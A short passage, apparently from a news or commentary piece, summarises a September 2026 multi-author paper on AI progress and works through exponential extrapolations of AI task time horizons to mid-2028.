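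AI could transform research even if its progress is no faster than exponential. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on the pace of AI development. Some tentative extrapolations in it suggest that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Steady exponential growth would be enough for this. If the time horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches about 1,700 hours by mid-2028, or ten months of full-time work. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches about six weeks of full-time work.
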